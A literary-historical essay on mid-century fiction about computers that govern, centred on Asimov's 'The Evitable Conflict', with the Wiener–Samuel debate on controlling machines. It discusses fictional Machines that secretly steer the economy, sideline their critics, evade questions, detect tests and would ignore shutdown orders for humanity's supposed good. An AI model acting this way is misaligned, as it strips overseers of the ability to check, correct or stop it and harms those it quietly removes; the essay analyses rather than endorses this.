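# Fiction of the 1950s and 1960s about computers that run the economy and defence

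## Computers, automation and the idea of a governing machine after 1945

Between 1950 and 1970 writers in the United States, Britain and Sweden published fiction about computers that run an economy, choose a government or command nuclear weapons. Six cases stand out. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers plan the world's production. Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) is about a country where machines do most of the work. From 1955 to 1961 Asimov wrote a group of stories about a giant computer called Multivac. *Fail-Safe* (1962), by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, is about the American system of nuclear command. The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published *The Tale of the Big Computer* in 1966 under the name Olof Johannesson. In the same year D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, which was filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970).

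In most of these works, people put the machine in charge themselves, usually for sensible reasons, and later find that they cannot tell whether its decisions are good. The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" describes a similar prospect, in which AI replaces people in many small steps and humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover.

### What the machines did

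The computers of the 1940s did arithmetic. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly built ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania for the US Army, to calculate firing tables, the printed sheets gun crews used to aim at a given range. The machine had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and performed some 5,000 additions a second. Its builders finished it at the end of 1945, after the war, and its first large job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

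Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar and logician, described the new American calculators in a December 1948 article in *Le Monde*, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021). He wrote that such a machine could work out a shell's trajectory in thirty seconds, less time than the shell takes to reach its target, while a skilled human calculator would need at least two days. People could check these results, because the equations came from physicists, a second team could repeat part of the sum by hand, and gunners could fire the gun and see where the shell landed.

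Offices began using computers within a few years. In 1951 the US Census Bureau took delivery of a UNIVAC, the commercial machine that grew out of Eckert and Mauchly's work. The British catering firm J. Lyons ran bakery accounts on its own computer the same year, and General Electric began to compute a factory payroll by machine in 1954. These machines did large amounts of dull work. An advertisement in the April 1962 issue of Computers and Automation, a trade magazine, describes a typical job for a data-processing bureau. Projecting a client's yearly production from nine months of records took 10,000 punched cards, 40,000 additions and 20,000 multiplications. Clerks could have done the same work more slowly. The wider public saw the computer as more glamorous, partly because CBS had used a UNIVAC to forecast the 1952 presidential election on air.

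SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, came much closer to the fiction. It was the US Air Force's network for detecting and intercepting Soviet bombers. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed it and IBM built the computers. The first direction centre opened in New Jersey in 1958, more than twenty were working by the early 1960s, and the Air Force kept parts of the system running into the early 1980s. Each centre had two computers, one working and one on standby. Each computer had roughly 50,000 vacuum tubes and weighed some 250 tons.

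Radar stations sent their readings to the centre over telephone lines. The computer combined them into tracks, displayed the tracks on screens and calculated the course by which a fighter could meet an intruder. It could also send steering instructions to the fighter's autopilot. The system was called "semi-automatic" because it left some tasks to people. Operators pointed a light gun at a track to call up information and decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Officers chose the weapon and gave the order. But they made these decisions from a picture that the computer had assembled, at a pace that the bombers set. An operator had no practical way to go back to the raw radar returns and redraw the picture.

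### Cybernetics and Dubarle's governing machine

The theory behind many of these fictions is cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener described in *God and Golem, Inc.* as "the study of control and communication in machines and living beings". Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his book *Cybernetics* came out in October 1948. The central idea of cybernetics is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off according to the difference. A person reaching for a glass does something similar, using sight to judge how far the hand still has to go. Wiener held that the same mathematics describes both, and that both depend on the information that comes back and how quickly it arrives.

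Norbert Wiener took the name "cybernetics" from the Greek word for a ship's steersman. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that Wiener did not know the physicist Ampère had already used the word in 1834 for the science of government. If an economy or a state is a system that receives information and corrects its course, then in principle a machine could steer it.

Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics*, headed "Towards the governing machine", appeared about two months after the book, when hardly any true computers existed. He began by noting that, besides calculating, the new machines gather information and turn it into knowledge or decisions. Anti-aircraft predictors already forecast where a pilot would fly. He thought machines could feasibly run a postal cheque office, and that a machine to manage a bank was not much further off.

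The economy and public opinion, he continued, also show statistical regularities. A machine could collect figures on production and markets, account for average human psychology and the measures open to a government, and work out the most probable course of events. Political life resembles the games the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed, though with many players and incomplete rules. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player on every question, and the only one able to coordinate all the others. Playing well would then be enough, without violence, to make any opponent choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

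Dubarle did not expect a governing machine soon. He thought that the volume of information was too great and that human affairs change their own rules as people react to events. He cited the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. In his view, predictions could hold steady only if the mass of players remained unaware of what was going on and informed players exploited this, or if the players were willing to leave matters to one or a few leaders, given a privileged position in the game for the sake of stability. He ended, in a passage Triclot quotes, by describing a world city where the "statistical happiness" of the masses depends on deliberate injustice.

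The condition of willingness matters most for the fiction because it makes consent part of the mechanism. People who trust the planner behave as the plan expects, so the plan works and the trust looks justified. Dubarle stated this in a paragraph, as a deduction about games, and had no evidence that any population would behave this way. Although he had imagined the governing machine as a dystopia, he joined the French circle for cybernetic studies and later sat on a terminology committee of the French operational research society. Triclot argues that the machine, without the dystopia, became one of the main French ideas of what a computer is for.

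### Wiener's worry in 1950 and in 1960

Wiener took up Dubarle's review in a book for general readers, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He thought the machine was far too crude to act independently, and he was more afraid of the people who would own it. A small group might use such machines to tighten its control over everyone else, or political leaders might govern by methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. Triclot, in *Has the cyber-world become a reality?*, therefore lists the view that governing machines are an illusion among Wiener's principles. Wiener also warned that the automatic machine is the exact economic equivalent of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. Vonnegut drew on this side of his thought for *Player Piano*, to Wiener's annoyance.

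Ten years later Wiener had changed his emphasis because of machines that learn. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a checkers program that improved with practice. As Wiener describes it, the program scores each legal move by combining several factors, such as pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest score. From time to time it stops to review past games and find which weighting of the factors would have fitted the games that ended in a win, then resumes play with that weighting. After ten to twenty hours of play and review, it could beat Samuel.

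In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture printed in *Science* in May 1960, Wiener (1960) rejected the common view that a machine's owners can step in whenever they like because nothing can come out of it except what somebody put in. He conceded that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build. But understanding takes time, possibly years, and the machine may finish its task in seconds, so criticism may come too late to matter, just as a driver who controls the brakes can still hit a wall by reacting too slowly.

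Programming makes this worse because it leaves designers and operators without a working grasp of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. People also need information before they can intervene. Wiener, who had worked with physiologists, compared the situation with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients have sound muscles but fall because they cannot sense where their limbs are. An operator can likewise have a hand on the switch but no way of knowing when to use it. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

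Norbert Wiener argued that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better make sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He applied this rule to nuclear war, where he thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button. The makers of such a machine could not train it on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the nation.

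Wiener's argument depends on the machine's actions being fast and irrevocable, and it weakens where either condition is missing. His bottle factory fails slowly, because the owner neglects the stockroom for half a year, and a monthly inventory would have saved him. Wiener seems to have recognised this weakness himself. In an interview with *U.S. News & World Report*, he described the danger of computers gaining the upper hand as "essentially intellectual laziness", which is a fault of people and offices, however fast the machine is.

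### Samuel's reply

Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts that newspapers covering the dispute set Wiener against the IBM expert Arthur Samuel. They presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had imagined machines evolving to dominate mankind. Arthur Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, either stated in advance or derived from stated ones by rules that the programmer also supplied. Samuel argues that to think otherwise is to believe in magic or to deny that human beings have a will.

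Samuel never gave up this view. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and said that people ought in all justice to delegate some problems to machines. In draft comments from 1981, he still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained about people who blame the computer for human failings.

Samuel has the stronger argument about where a program's goals come from, at least for the machines of 1960, since his checkers program had no goals of its own. But Wiener's main point, which was about time and foresight, still stands. Samuel chose the factors and the rule for adjusting them, but the weights came from the record of play, and he could not beat the resulting program. Although every move followed from his instructions, he could not have predicted the next one. His reply also doesn't address wrong instructions. If a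 programmer specifies maximum output when the owner wanted profit, the machine carries out the programmer's intention perfectly and ruins the owner. With a large system it is also unclear whose intention counts, since one group writes the program, another supplies the data and a third lives with the outcome. Samuel also concedes, in his remark about human failings, that these failings pass through the machine and somebody has to catch them.

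### Three ways to check a machine

Catching them can mean several things, and the six works differ in which of these fails. Suppose, for example, that a bank uses a computer to accept or refuse loans, and it turns down a shopkeeper.

To *follow the working*, a clerk traces or repeats the calculation that led to the decision. The clerk takes the shopkeeper's income, debts and years in business, applies the bank's rules in order, and checks whether they lead to the same refusal. This requires access to the rules, the training to apply them, and time.

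A loan officer who cannot read the program can still judge its results by comparing them with a standard that does not come from the computer. The officer can ask another lender how a shopkeeper repaid an earlier loan, or count how many of the applicants the computer approved have since defaulted. If the only available figures come from the same computer, the officer has no independent standard for comparison.

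*Overriding* means that a person successfully refuses, changes or stops the computer's decision. A manager who grants a shopkeeper a loan that the computer refused has overridden it if the shopkeeper gets the money. If the system cancels the payment overnight, the manager has only objected. Managers can also lose the power to override gradually, if head office penalises every manager who departs from the computer's answer until none of them does.

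*Delegation* means handing a decision to a machine while a person or office remains formally responsible for it, as a manager does by signing a letter. This is not sinister in itself. Most of what office computers did in the 1950s was delegation that anyone could check. Delegation becomes a problem when someone still signs for the decisions but they are no longer checked.

These distinctions also clarify the 1960 dispute between Samuel and Wiener. Samuel assures readers that a machine's working can be followed because somebody wrote its rules. Wiener answers that following them may take longer than the machine needs to act. In checkers, Samuel could judge the result without understanding the program's play, because the board shows who won independently of the program. But for nuclear war, the only scores available beforehand come from a war game that people designed, and the real result comes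 only once. Wiener's example of the patient with ataxia shows that overriding a machine depends on being able to follow its working or judge its result, since a person who can do neither has no reason to intervene at one moment rather than another.

### The fiction around the six cases

Stories about dependence on machines are older than the computer. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Automation* traces the dream that machinery would free people from labour, and the fear that went with it, through Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), where people who rely totally on an automatic system are helpless when it breaks down. The entry gives *Player Piano* as an example of the grimmer imagery of the 1950s. But in the same years several writers around John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding*, argued that robots and computers would be a great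 asset if people learned to use them responsibly. The robot stories of Asimov, Campbell's best-known contributor, take this view.

The earliest survey of fictional computers in particular is Marcia Ascher's *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (1962), published in the December issue of the industry magazine *Computers and Automation*. Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, sorted a few dozen stories by theme and found that the old plot of the machine that turns on its maker had become less common. She suggested that robots had taken over that role, and that Asimov's rules for them, beginning with the rule that a robot may not harm a human being, had made even robots safe. Pessimistic stories were in the minority. Writers far more often insisted that people remain responsible for decisions, and most of them extended something that computers already did or that somebody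 was seriously proposing.

In many of her examples, a safeguard fails. In Robert Wells's "Alicia Marches on Washington" (1961), a woman tries to return $86.16 that the tax office refunded to her by mistake. She works her way up to the head of the system, which is a computer, and learns that no human brain could grasp the complexities. The computer tells her that it does not make mistakes. In Michael Shaara's "2066: Election Day" (1956), a computer examines candidates for the presidency and picks the best qualified, but a small group who know exactly how it works choose the winner by fooling it. In Poul Anderson's "Sam Hall" (1953), the chief programmer of a police state puts the same kind of knowledge to better use, bringing the state down by feeding false records into its computer. In Shaara's and Anderson's stories, the few people who understand how the computer works have power over everyone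 else.

Ascher also argued that delegating work to a computer can settle a decision before any person considers it. Defenders of the computer say that it only gathers and analyses information and that a human being decides. She replied that the final decision is "merely a last obvious step" once the programmers have settled which questions to ask and which information counts. Her objection applies even when the operator is conscientious and has ample time, so it covers more cases than Wiener's argument from speed.

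Ascher did not claim that her survey was complete. Of the six cases, it covers only the Multivac stories, and of those only "Franchise" (1955). It also discusses another Asimov story, "The Feeling of Power" (1958), in which a man rediscovers pencil-and-paper arithmetic in a world that leaves all calculation to computers. She left out "The Evitable Conflict" and *Player Piano*. *Fail-Safe* had only just been published, and the books by Alfvén and Jones came out four years later. By then Good (1966), a British statistician writing about machines more intelligent than any person, had remarked that the problem of controlling them was "so seldom" raised outside science fiction. Ascher quotes a 1961 editorial in an Ithaca newspaper that reminded readers uneasy about this problem that "one can always pull out the plug".

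## Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950): four Machines run the world economy

"The Evitable Conflict" first appeared in the June 1950 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* and is the last story in *I, Robot*, a collection of robot stories (Asimov, 1950). Little happens in it. Two people try to work out why computers that supposedly cannot make mistakes are making them, and one shows the other his notes from interviews with four officials around the world. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an online essay on fictional automata, fairly describes the story as "almost a dramatized essay".

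### The world of 2052

The nations of the Earth have merged into four Regions, which formed a Federation in 2044. Each Region has a Vice-Co-ordinator and one Machine, a giant computer that plans the Region's economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, oversees them from New York and is finishing his second term.

| Region | Main territory | Population | Capital | Vice-Co-ordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
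| Eastern | China, India, Burma, Indo-China, Indonesia | 1.7 billion | Shanghai | Ching Hso-lin |
| Tropic | Most of Africa and Latin America, Arabia, Iran | 500 million | Capital City, in Nigeria | Lincoln Ngoma |
| European | Continental Europe without Russia, the Mediterranean coasts, Argentina, Chile, Uruguay | 300 million | Geneva | Madame Szegeczowska |
| Northern | North America above the Rio Grande, the former Soviet Union, Britain, Australia, New Zealand | 800 million | Ottawa | Hiram Mackenzie |

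Byerley explains how this came about to his guest, Susan Calvin, who has spent her career at U.S. Robots studying robot behaviour. Every age, he says, has had a conflict that people thought only force could settle. Europeans fought over whether the Hapsburgs or the Bourbons should rule the continent, and in the same centuries over whether it should be Catholic or Protestant. Later the great powers fought over colonies. Force settled none of these questions, which lapsed when economic and social conditions changed. The twentieth century's conflict was between economic systems, and because of atomic weapons humanity could not have survived fighting over it until it lapsed too.

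Byerley says that robots and interplanetary travel arrived in time, and that it then no longer seemed important "whether the world was Adam Smith or Karl Marx", because both systems had to adapt and ended in almost the same place. Factory owners can use their factories only as the Machine directs, and they accept this because they know it is the wisest course. Dubarle had written in 1948 that a governing machine would need people willing to leave matters to it. People in Asimov's world have good reason to be willing, since unemployment, shortages and war have ended.

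Troynovant suggests reading Asimov's robots as symbols of the socialist state and its planned economy. This reading fits the story's economic planning better than its ownership, which is still private. In 2052 companies compete, go bankrupt and have boards of directors, and a group of Spaniards can buy a mine, but owners no longer make most of the decisions about their property.

### The errors that alarm Byerley

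Byerley has noticed small discrepancies. World Steel has produced twenty thousand long tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule, and the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have fallen short since the spring. A hydroponics plant at Tientsin in China, which grows food in chemical solutions instead of soil, has been laying people off.

None of this does much harm. The surplus steel amounts to a few days of world demand at most, and mining experts can go to Almaden if things get worse. Byerley worries because the errors should not exist. Peace depends on the economy, which depends on public faith in the Machines, so he fears that these small errors may be the first step towards a final war.

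### Why nobody can follow the working

Byerley first asked for a check of the Machines, but Vincent Silver, the research director at U.S. Robots, told him that they correct themselves and that an error in their circuits would violate the laws of nature. When Byerley asked him to have his staff make sure anyway, Silver replied that no human could.

The reason is how U.S. Robots designed the Machines. A team of mathematicians worked for several years to calculate a positronic brain, the imaginary hardware of Asimov's robots, that could do similar calculations itself. They used this brain to calculate a more complicated one, used that one to calculate a third, and so on for ten steps. To follow how a Machine works, somebody would have to understand a design produced with a long line of earlier machines, then retrace a decision based on almost unlimited data. Wiener would later worry that people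 understand their machines too slowly to intervene in time, but Silver's staff could not understand theirs at any speed. Calvin, who is not a mathematician, wonders whether roboticists should now die out, "since we can no longer understand our own creations".

Such a chain can also pass on mistakes. If each step has a one in a hundred chance of introducing a flaw that no later step removes, the chance of at least one flaw after ten steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under 10 per cent. With a one in twenty chance at each step, it is about 40 per cent. Asimov gives no such figures, and Silver would answer that the Machines correct themselves. But a self-correcting circuit only makes sure that a Machine follows its design, so it will reproduce any fault in the design or in the designers' idea of a good economy.

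The four Machines cannot check one another either. Calvin says that each uses the other three's results as data and assumes they are perfect, so an error in one leads to false answers in all four. Nobody in the story proposes that one Machine audit another, and by her account the auditing Machine would already assume that the results it was checking were correct.

In strict secrecy, Byerley then gave the Machine the original data on steel, its own answer and the actual outcome, and asked it to explain the difference. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver could think of two interpretations. The Machine might have lacked data, which he thought unlikely. Or the First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm, might have prevented the Machine from admitting that it could give any answer implying such harm.

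At first Calvin cannot help Byerley. She interprets robots by how Asimov's three Laws conflict with each other. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The Machines are so specialised that the Laws hardly interact in them, and Calvin tells Byerley that her one method is "virtually useless" on them.

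### Four interviews

Byerley reasoned that if the Machines could not err, people must be giving them wrong data, and he set off round the world to find out who.

Ching, in Shanghai, is responsible for the welfare of half the people on Earth and cheerfully describes his job as largely a sinecure, because the Machine does all the work. He attributes the layoffs to small errors in the Machine's forecasts. The East lives mainly on yeast and grows some two thousand strains, each with its own chemical requirements. Public taste shifts from one flavour to another, and the Machine has to plan for both. Waste in the past year was less than a tenth of one per cent of total turnover. Byerley remembers that in the Machine's first years the figure was nearer a thousandth of one per cent. Ching replies that the yeast industry has grown twentyfold in the decade since, and that imperfections increase with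 complexity.

He does recall the curious case of Rama Vrasayana, who ran a plant that extracted iodine from brine. The Machine let a rival plant with a better process open in the same city and never warned Vrasayana to modernise or merge. He went bankrupt and took a lesser job as an engineer with his competitor.

Ngoma, in Capital City, thinks of the Machine as a labour-saving device that his Region could manage without. He blames labour troubles for the canal's delay, then remembers a cave-in, in which he thinks nobody died. The engineer in charge, Francisco Villafranca, had apparently failed to allow for the effect of heavy rain on the sides of the cut. When officials ran his original data through the Machine again, it gave a different answer from the one he had used. Villafranca insisted that he had followed the Machine's first answer and that it had since changed. Ngoma's office offered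 to keep him in a subordinate post, but he resigned. Ngoma would look up the papers for Byerley, but his files are disorganised.

In Geneva, Madame Szegeczowska regards Europe as an economic appendage of the North and doesn't mind. She compares it with Greece under Rome, which had peace and lived quietly on its art and philosophy. The Almaden mines belonged to Consolidated Cinnabar, a Northern company, and she suspects that its directors have not been consulting the Machine, whatever they told her. The company is now selling the mines to local Spaniards, who can be trusted to follow the Machine, and she expects no more trouble.

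Mackenzie, in Ottawa, has studied robotics and thinks his three colleagues should have too. He explains why false data would not fool the Machine. People call a datum wrong when it disagrees with everything else they know, and the Machine applies the same test. If someone enters 57 degrees Fahrenheit as the average July temperature in Iowa, it will not give an answer. To deceive it, a saboteur would have to invent a set of figures that agree with one another and are wrong too subtly for the Machine to detect, which Mackenzie considers beyond human capacity.

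Each official has a sensible local explanation for the trouble, and each error is about the size they would expect from ordinary bad luck. Only someone who visits all four offices has reason to suspect a pattern.

### The cotton buyers and Hayek's argument

Mackenzie also warns Byerley against thinking that the Machine knows everything, citing his own experience of the cotton industry, which still employs experienced buyers. A buyer pulls a tuft from a random bale, looks at it, feels it, teases it apart, listens to it crackle and perhaps touches it with the tongue, then assigns the whole lot to one of about a dozen classes. Prices and blends depend on that judgement. No textile chemist knows exactly what the buyer is testing, and the buyer can't explain it either, so the Machine has no data to work from and cannot yet replace the buyers.

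The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related argument against central planning five years earlier, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant facts. No single mind does, because the facts are scattered among all the people involved in fragments that are often contradictory. Experts can collect scientific knowledge in one place, but not what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty.

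Such knowledge is lost before it reaches a planner. To compile statistics, an office has to treat items as alike even when they differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that the planner must leave these decisions to the "man on the spot", who also needs to know about conditions elsewhere and learns about them from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

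Both arguments leave a place for human judgement, but for different reasons. The cotton buyer cannot put his knowledge into words. The shipper could easily tell a planner about the half-empty steamer, but the news would arrive too late or be lost in an average. Mackenzie says that the Machine cannot replace the buyers *yet*, and that gap may close one day if a chemist finds out which properties of the fibre the buyer responds to. Better measurement would not answer Hayek's objection, since he held that economic problems arise only from change, and circumstances change every day.

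Hayek and Mackenzie also differ over what the person on the spot should do. Hayek thinks this person should make the decision, while Mackenzie thinks people should discover new data and think of good questions, and leave the rest to the Machine. Villafranca, standing beside his own canal, is as clear an example of the man on the spot as the story has, but his superiors believe the Machine over him.

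Asimov largely assumes away the difficulty of collecting the facts by giving his Machines a "nearly infinite" supply of them. Hayek conceded that it is "just conceptually possible" for a mind with all the information to reach the result that prices produce. The Machines' supply still has gaps, though. Ngoma laughs about a labour shortage in Mexico that arose because there were too few women nearby and nobody had thought to feed the Machine sexual data.

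A planner can, however, learn from people's actions what they cannot state or do not want to report. A planner who records how a cotton buyer grades a thousand lots, and how each lot later spins, may learn to predict the grades without the buyer explaining them. Samuel's checkers program obtained its weights in a similar way, from the record of games. Hayek's objection still holds for circumstances that arise for the first time, but it is weaker for habits. Calvin's solution to the mystery depends on the Machines having learned people's habits from what they do.

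### Calvin's solution

Byerley concludes that the Machines give correct answers and somebody is ignoring them. Silver has told him that the Machines cannot be out of order and Mackenzie that they cannot accept false data, and he feels he must believe both men. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a small organisation that opposes the Machines. Its members include heads of factories and directors who hate being "the Machine's office-boy". Five directors of World Steel belong to it, as do Vrasayana, Villafranca and at least one man at Consolidated Cinnabar. Byerley thinks they are causing trouble to destroy public faith in the Machines and regain power. He plans to outlaw the Society, dismiss its members from every responsible post and require an oath of anyone who applies for an executive or technical job.

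Calvin tells him that this will not work, because the Machines correct for disobedience. Whenever an executive departs from his instructions, what he does becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machine learns how far he tends to depart and in which direction, and adjusts its next answer so that his disobedience produces the right result. For example, if the best output for a steel mill is 100 units and its director always makes 5 per cent more than the Machine recommends, the Machine recommends about 95.2 units and the mill produces 100.

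If Calvin is right, disobedience cannot have caused the errors, because the Machines would have allowed for it. She has also accepted that the Machines do not fail and cannot be deceived. She concludes that nothing is wrong and that the Machines intended these results.

To explain why, she revises the First Law. The Machines work for all humanity rather than for particular people, as ordinary robots do, so she reasons that their First Law must read: "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." Economic disruption does humanity the most harm, and the most likely cause of future disruption is the destruction of the Machines. They must therefore protect themselves for humanity's sake. Because the Society threatens them, they arrange for its members to lose their positions. Vrasayana loses his factory, Villafranca his canal and Consolidated Cinnabar its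 mines, and the directors of World Steel are losing control of their company or soon will. None of these people goes hungry, because a Machine may harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater number.

Calvin infers this version of the law from the Machines' function; no engineer in the story wrote it. The original law concerns acts that an observer can recognise, such as striking someone, whereas harm to humanity has to be estimated, and in the story the Machines make the estimate. Self-preservation ordinarily comes last among the Laws, but if humanity would suffer without the Machines, the First Law requires them to protect themselves. The First Law also overrides obedience, so a Machine would presumably disregard an order to shut down.

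Byerley objects that Calvin doesn't really know any of this. She admits she is guessing, based on a lifetime's experience with robots, though earlier that evening she told him that her experience hardly applied to the Machines.

### Whether anyone could tell steering from failure

Calvin's theory explains why so many of the people in trouble belong to the Society, whereas a random fault in a Machine would not single them out. Byerley's theory explains this equally well, though, since people who ignore good advice can be expected to do badly. The pattern is also weaker than it looks, because Byerley picked the cases and counted neither the members who prospered nor the errors that hurt outsiders. The Society also draws its members from directors and heads of factories, whose names come up whenever a large enterprise gets into difficulties. Neither Byerley nor Calvin mentions any connection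 between the Society and the layoffs at Tientsin, one of the errors that first worried Byerley, and Vrasayana made iodine somewhere else.

The waste in the East also doesn't fit her account well. It has grown up to a hundredfold, far more than anyone would need to bankrupt one iodine manufacturer. Growing complexity might explain the increase, or a Machine that is slowly getting worse.

Calvin's other piece of evidence is the Machine's reply that the matter "admits of no explanation." She argues that the Machine did not deny that an explanation existed but was unwilling to admit one, because people would suffer from knowing it. This is a strained reading, since the phrase ordinarily means that nobody can explain the matter. Even on her reading, the reply does not show whether the Machine harmed people on purpose or by accident. Silver had already suggested that the First Law would prevent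 a Machine from acknowledging an answer that caused harm, so a defective Machine that had harmed people by accident would be just as silent.

Villafranca's canal came closest to a real test. If he told the truth, the Machine gave two different answers to the same problem, and a dated copy of the first would have proved it. Ngoma's office accepted the second answer and attributed the discrepancy to a mistake by the engineer. Officials could also have submitted the same engineering problem twice, once under a Society member's name and once under somebody else's, to see whether the advice differed. But Mackenzie has explained that the Machine detects invented data, an ability that protects it against sabotage and would also help it recognise a test.

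This leaves people with little to judge the results by. An owner who loses money ordinarily learns something from the loss, but in 2052 the Machine approves the competitor's new plant, so Vrasayana's bankruptcy is not independent evidence about his management or the Machine's advice. People can still see for themselves that nobody is starving and that there is no war. Calvin weakens even this standard when she says that nobody knows what humanity's ultimate good requires. She suggests that it might be a pastoral society with fewer people, complete urbanisation or a rigid caste system, and that the Machines would take humanity there, preferably without telling anyone. Under her theory, a serious decline in living standards could count as progress.

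Byerley is right that a Machine cannot enforce obedience, and any executive can refuse an instruction. But the refusal has no effect if the Machine has already allowed for it, which depends on the executive having steady habits. If the steel director in the example found out about the correction, he could follow instructions exactly one month and exceed them by 10 per cent the next, and the Machine's adjustment would then make his results worse. Calvin thinks the Machines keep their methods secret because the truth would make people unhappy and hurt their pride, but secrecy also keeps the correction working.

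Executives acting together could still abandon the Machines altogether, and Byerley fears that the Society will try this. Calvin answers that the Machines deal with such people before they can organise, by controlling the economy in which they earn their living. She predicts that the Machines would also obstruct Byerley's ban, although it is aimed at their enemies, but she gives no reason. A purge with loyalty oaths would presumably hurt far more people than the quiet loss of a few posts, and the Machines would have to take that harm into account.

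Calvin's whole argument assumes that the Machines do not fail. She and Byerley have accepted this from Silver, even though he told them he cannot check it. Without that assumption, the most likely explanation for the surplus steel is that a very complicated computer made a mistake.

### Horror and approval

When Calvin has finished, Byerley objects that, if she is right, so is the Society, and mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had any. People were always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war and economic forces they did not understand, and now the Machines understand these forces. "How horrible!" says Byerley. Just before the fire goes out, Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!", because all conflicts are now avoidable and only the Machines are inevitable.

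Readers disagree about whether people are better off under the Machines. LitCharts' *I, Robot*, a study guide, adopts Calvin's view and concludes that people are much better off with the Machines regulating them. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, an unsigned commentary, finds a tension throughout the story between anxiety about losing control and the claim that people never had any. A March 2026 essay in Deseret News holds that Asimov leaves the question to his readers.

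Calvin's comparison with climate and war is the weakest part of her case. People gained some control over famine and disease because natural forces do not respond to attempts to master them, whereas the Machines, as she describes them, arrange for people who work against them to lose their jobs. Still, the Machines bring real benefits. Byerley believes that without them there will be another war, with atomic weapons, and he was ready to suspend basic civil liberties to protect them. The people of 2052 are well fed and safe but have little influence over what happens next, a condition close to the gradual disempowerment that researchers described in 2025.

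The preceding story in the book, "Evidence", complicates the disagreement between Byerley and Calvin. When Byerley is running for mayor, a political opponent accuses him of being a robot. The First Law forbids a robot to hit a human being, so Byerley appears to disprove the charge by punching a heckler in front of a crowd. Calvin tells a reporter that he is human, and he wins the election. She later remarks to him that a robot could strike a man who was merely another robot. Byerley arranged to have his body atomised at his death, so nobody can settle the matter, but Calvin believes he was a robot. Byerley, who is horrified on humanity's behalf in "The Evitable Conflict", may therefore be a robot himself, and Calvin, who approves, says that she likes robots considerably better than human beings.

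In the same conversation, Calvin describes her ideal ruler as a robot incapable of tyranny or corruption. It would leave office after a decent term to spare people the hurt of learning that a robot had governed them. The Machines also conceal their rule, but they have no term of office.

Asimov's own politics partly favour Calvin's side. Reger, in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (2025), traces a liking for strong central government through Asimov's fiction and essays. In his 1987 editorial "Unification", Asimov answered a reader who disliked stories that placed the United States under a world or interplanetary government. He argued that peoples who unite have fared better. His examples were the Greek city-states, which refused to unite and fell to Macedon and then Rome, and the thirteen American states, which gave up some of their powers and prospered. He wrote that somebody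 would always govern him, "either a distant bureaucrat, or the neighborhood bully", and that he preferred the bureaucrat.

Reger traces this outlook to the ending of "The Evitable Conflict", which he reads as favouring systems that make people cooperate even against their inclinations. He links the story to the years just after the founding of the United Nations, when a world government seemed less remote than it does now. Asimov's hopes for the UN did not last, and by 1975 he was calling it a "rather despicable forum" for national ambitions.

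This evidence is better support for the idea that Asimov welcomed the Federation than for the idea that he welcomed the Machines. The editorial came thirty-seven years after the story, and citizens have more control over a distant bureaucrat than over a Machine. They can find out a bureaucrat's name, appeal against his rulings and vote for a government that will dismiss him, but they can do none of this with a Machine that hides its reasons and removes its critics from influential posts.

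According to Reger, Asimov later came to doubt that galactic empires were good for anybody, and in *Foundation's Edge* (1982) his hero refuses to hand the galaxy to either of two well-meaning elites. But he also kept the idea of a robot guardian who works for humanity as a whole, and had it act far more drastically. In *Robots and Empire* (1985) two robots let a plot go ahead that will slowly make the Earth uninhabitable, because they judge that humanity will be better off if it has to settle other planets. They act on the same widened First Law that Calvin used to explain why a man in the Eastern Region lost his iodine plant.

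## Vonnegut's Player Piano (1952): a planning computer and people without work

Nobody checks the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", because nobody understands them. The planning computer in Kurt Vonnegut's first novel is more ordinary. Engineers built it, keep adding to it, and know how to enter a question and read the answer, but they don't check its decisions either.

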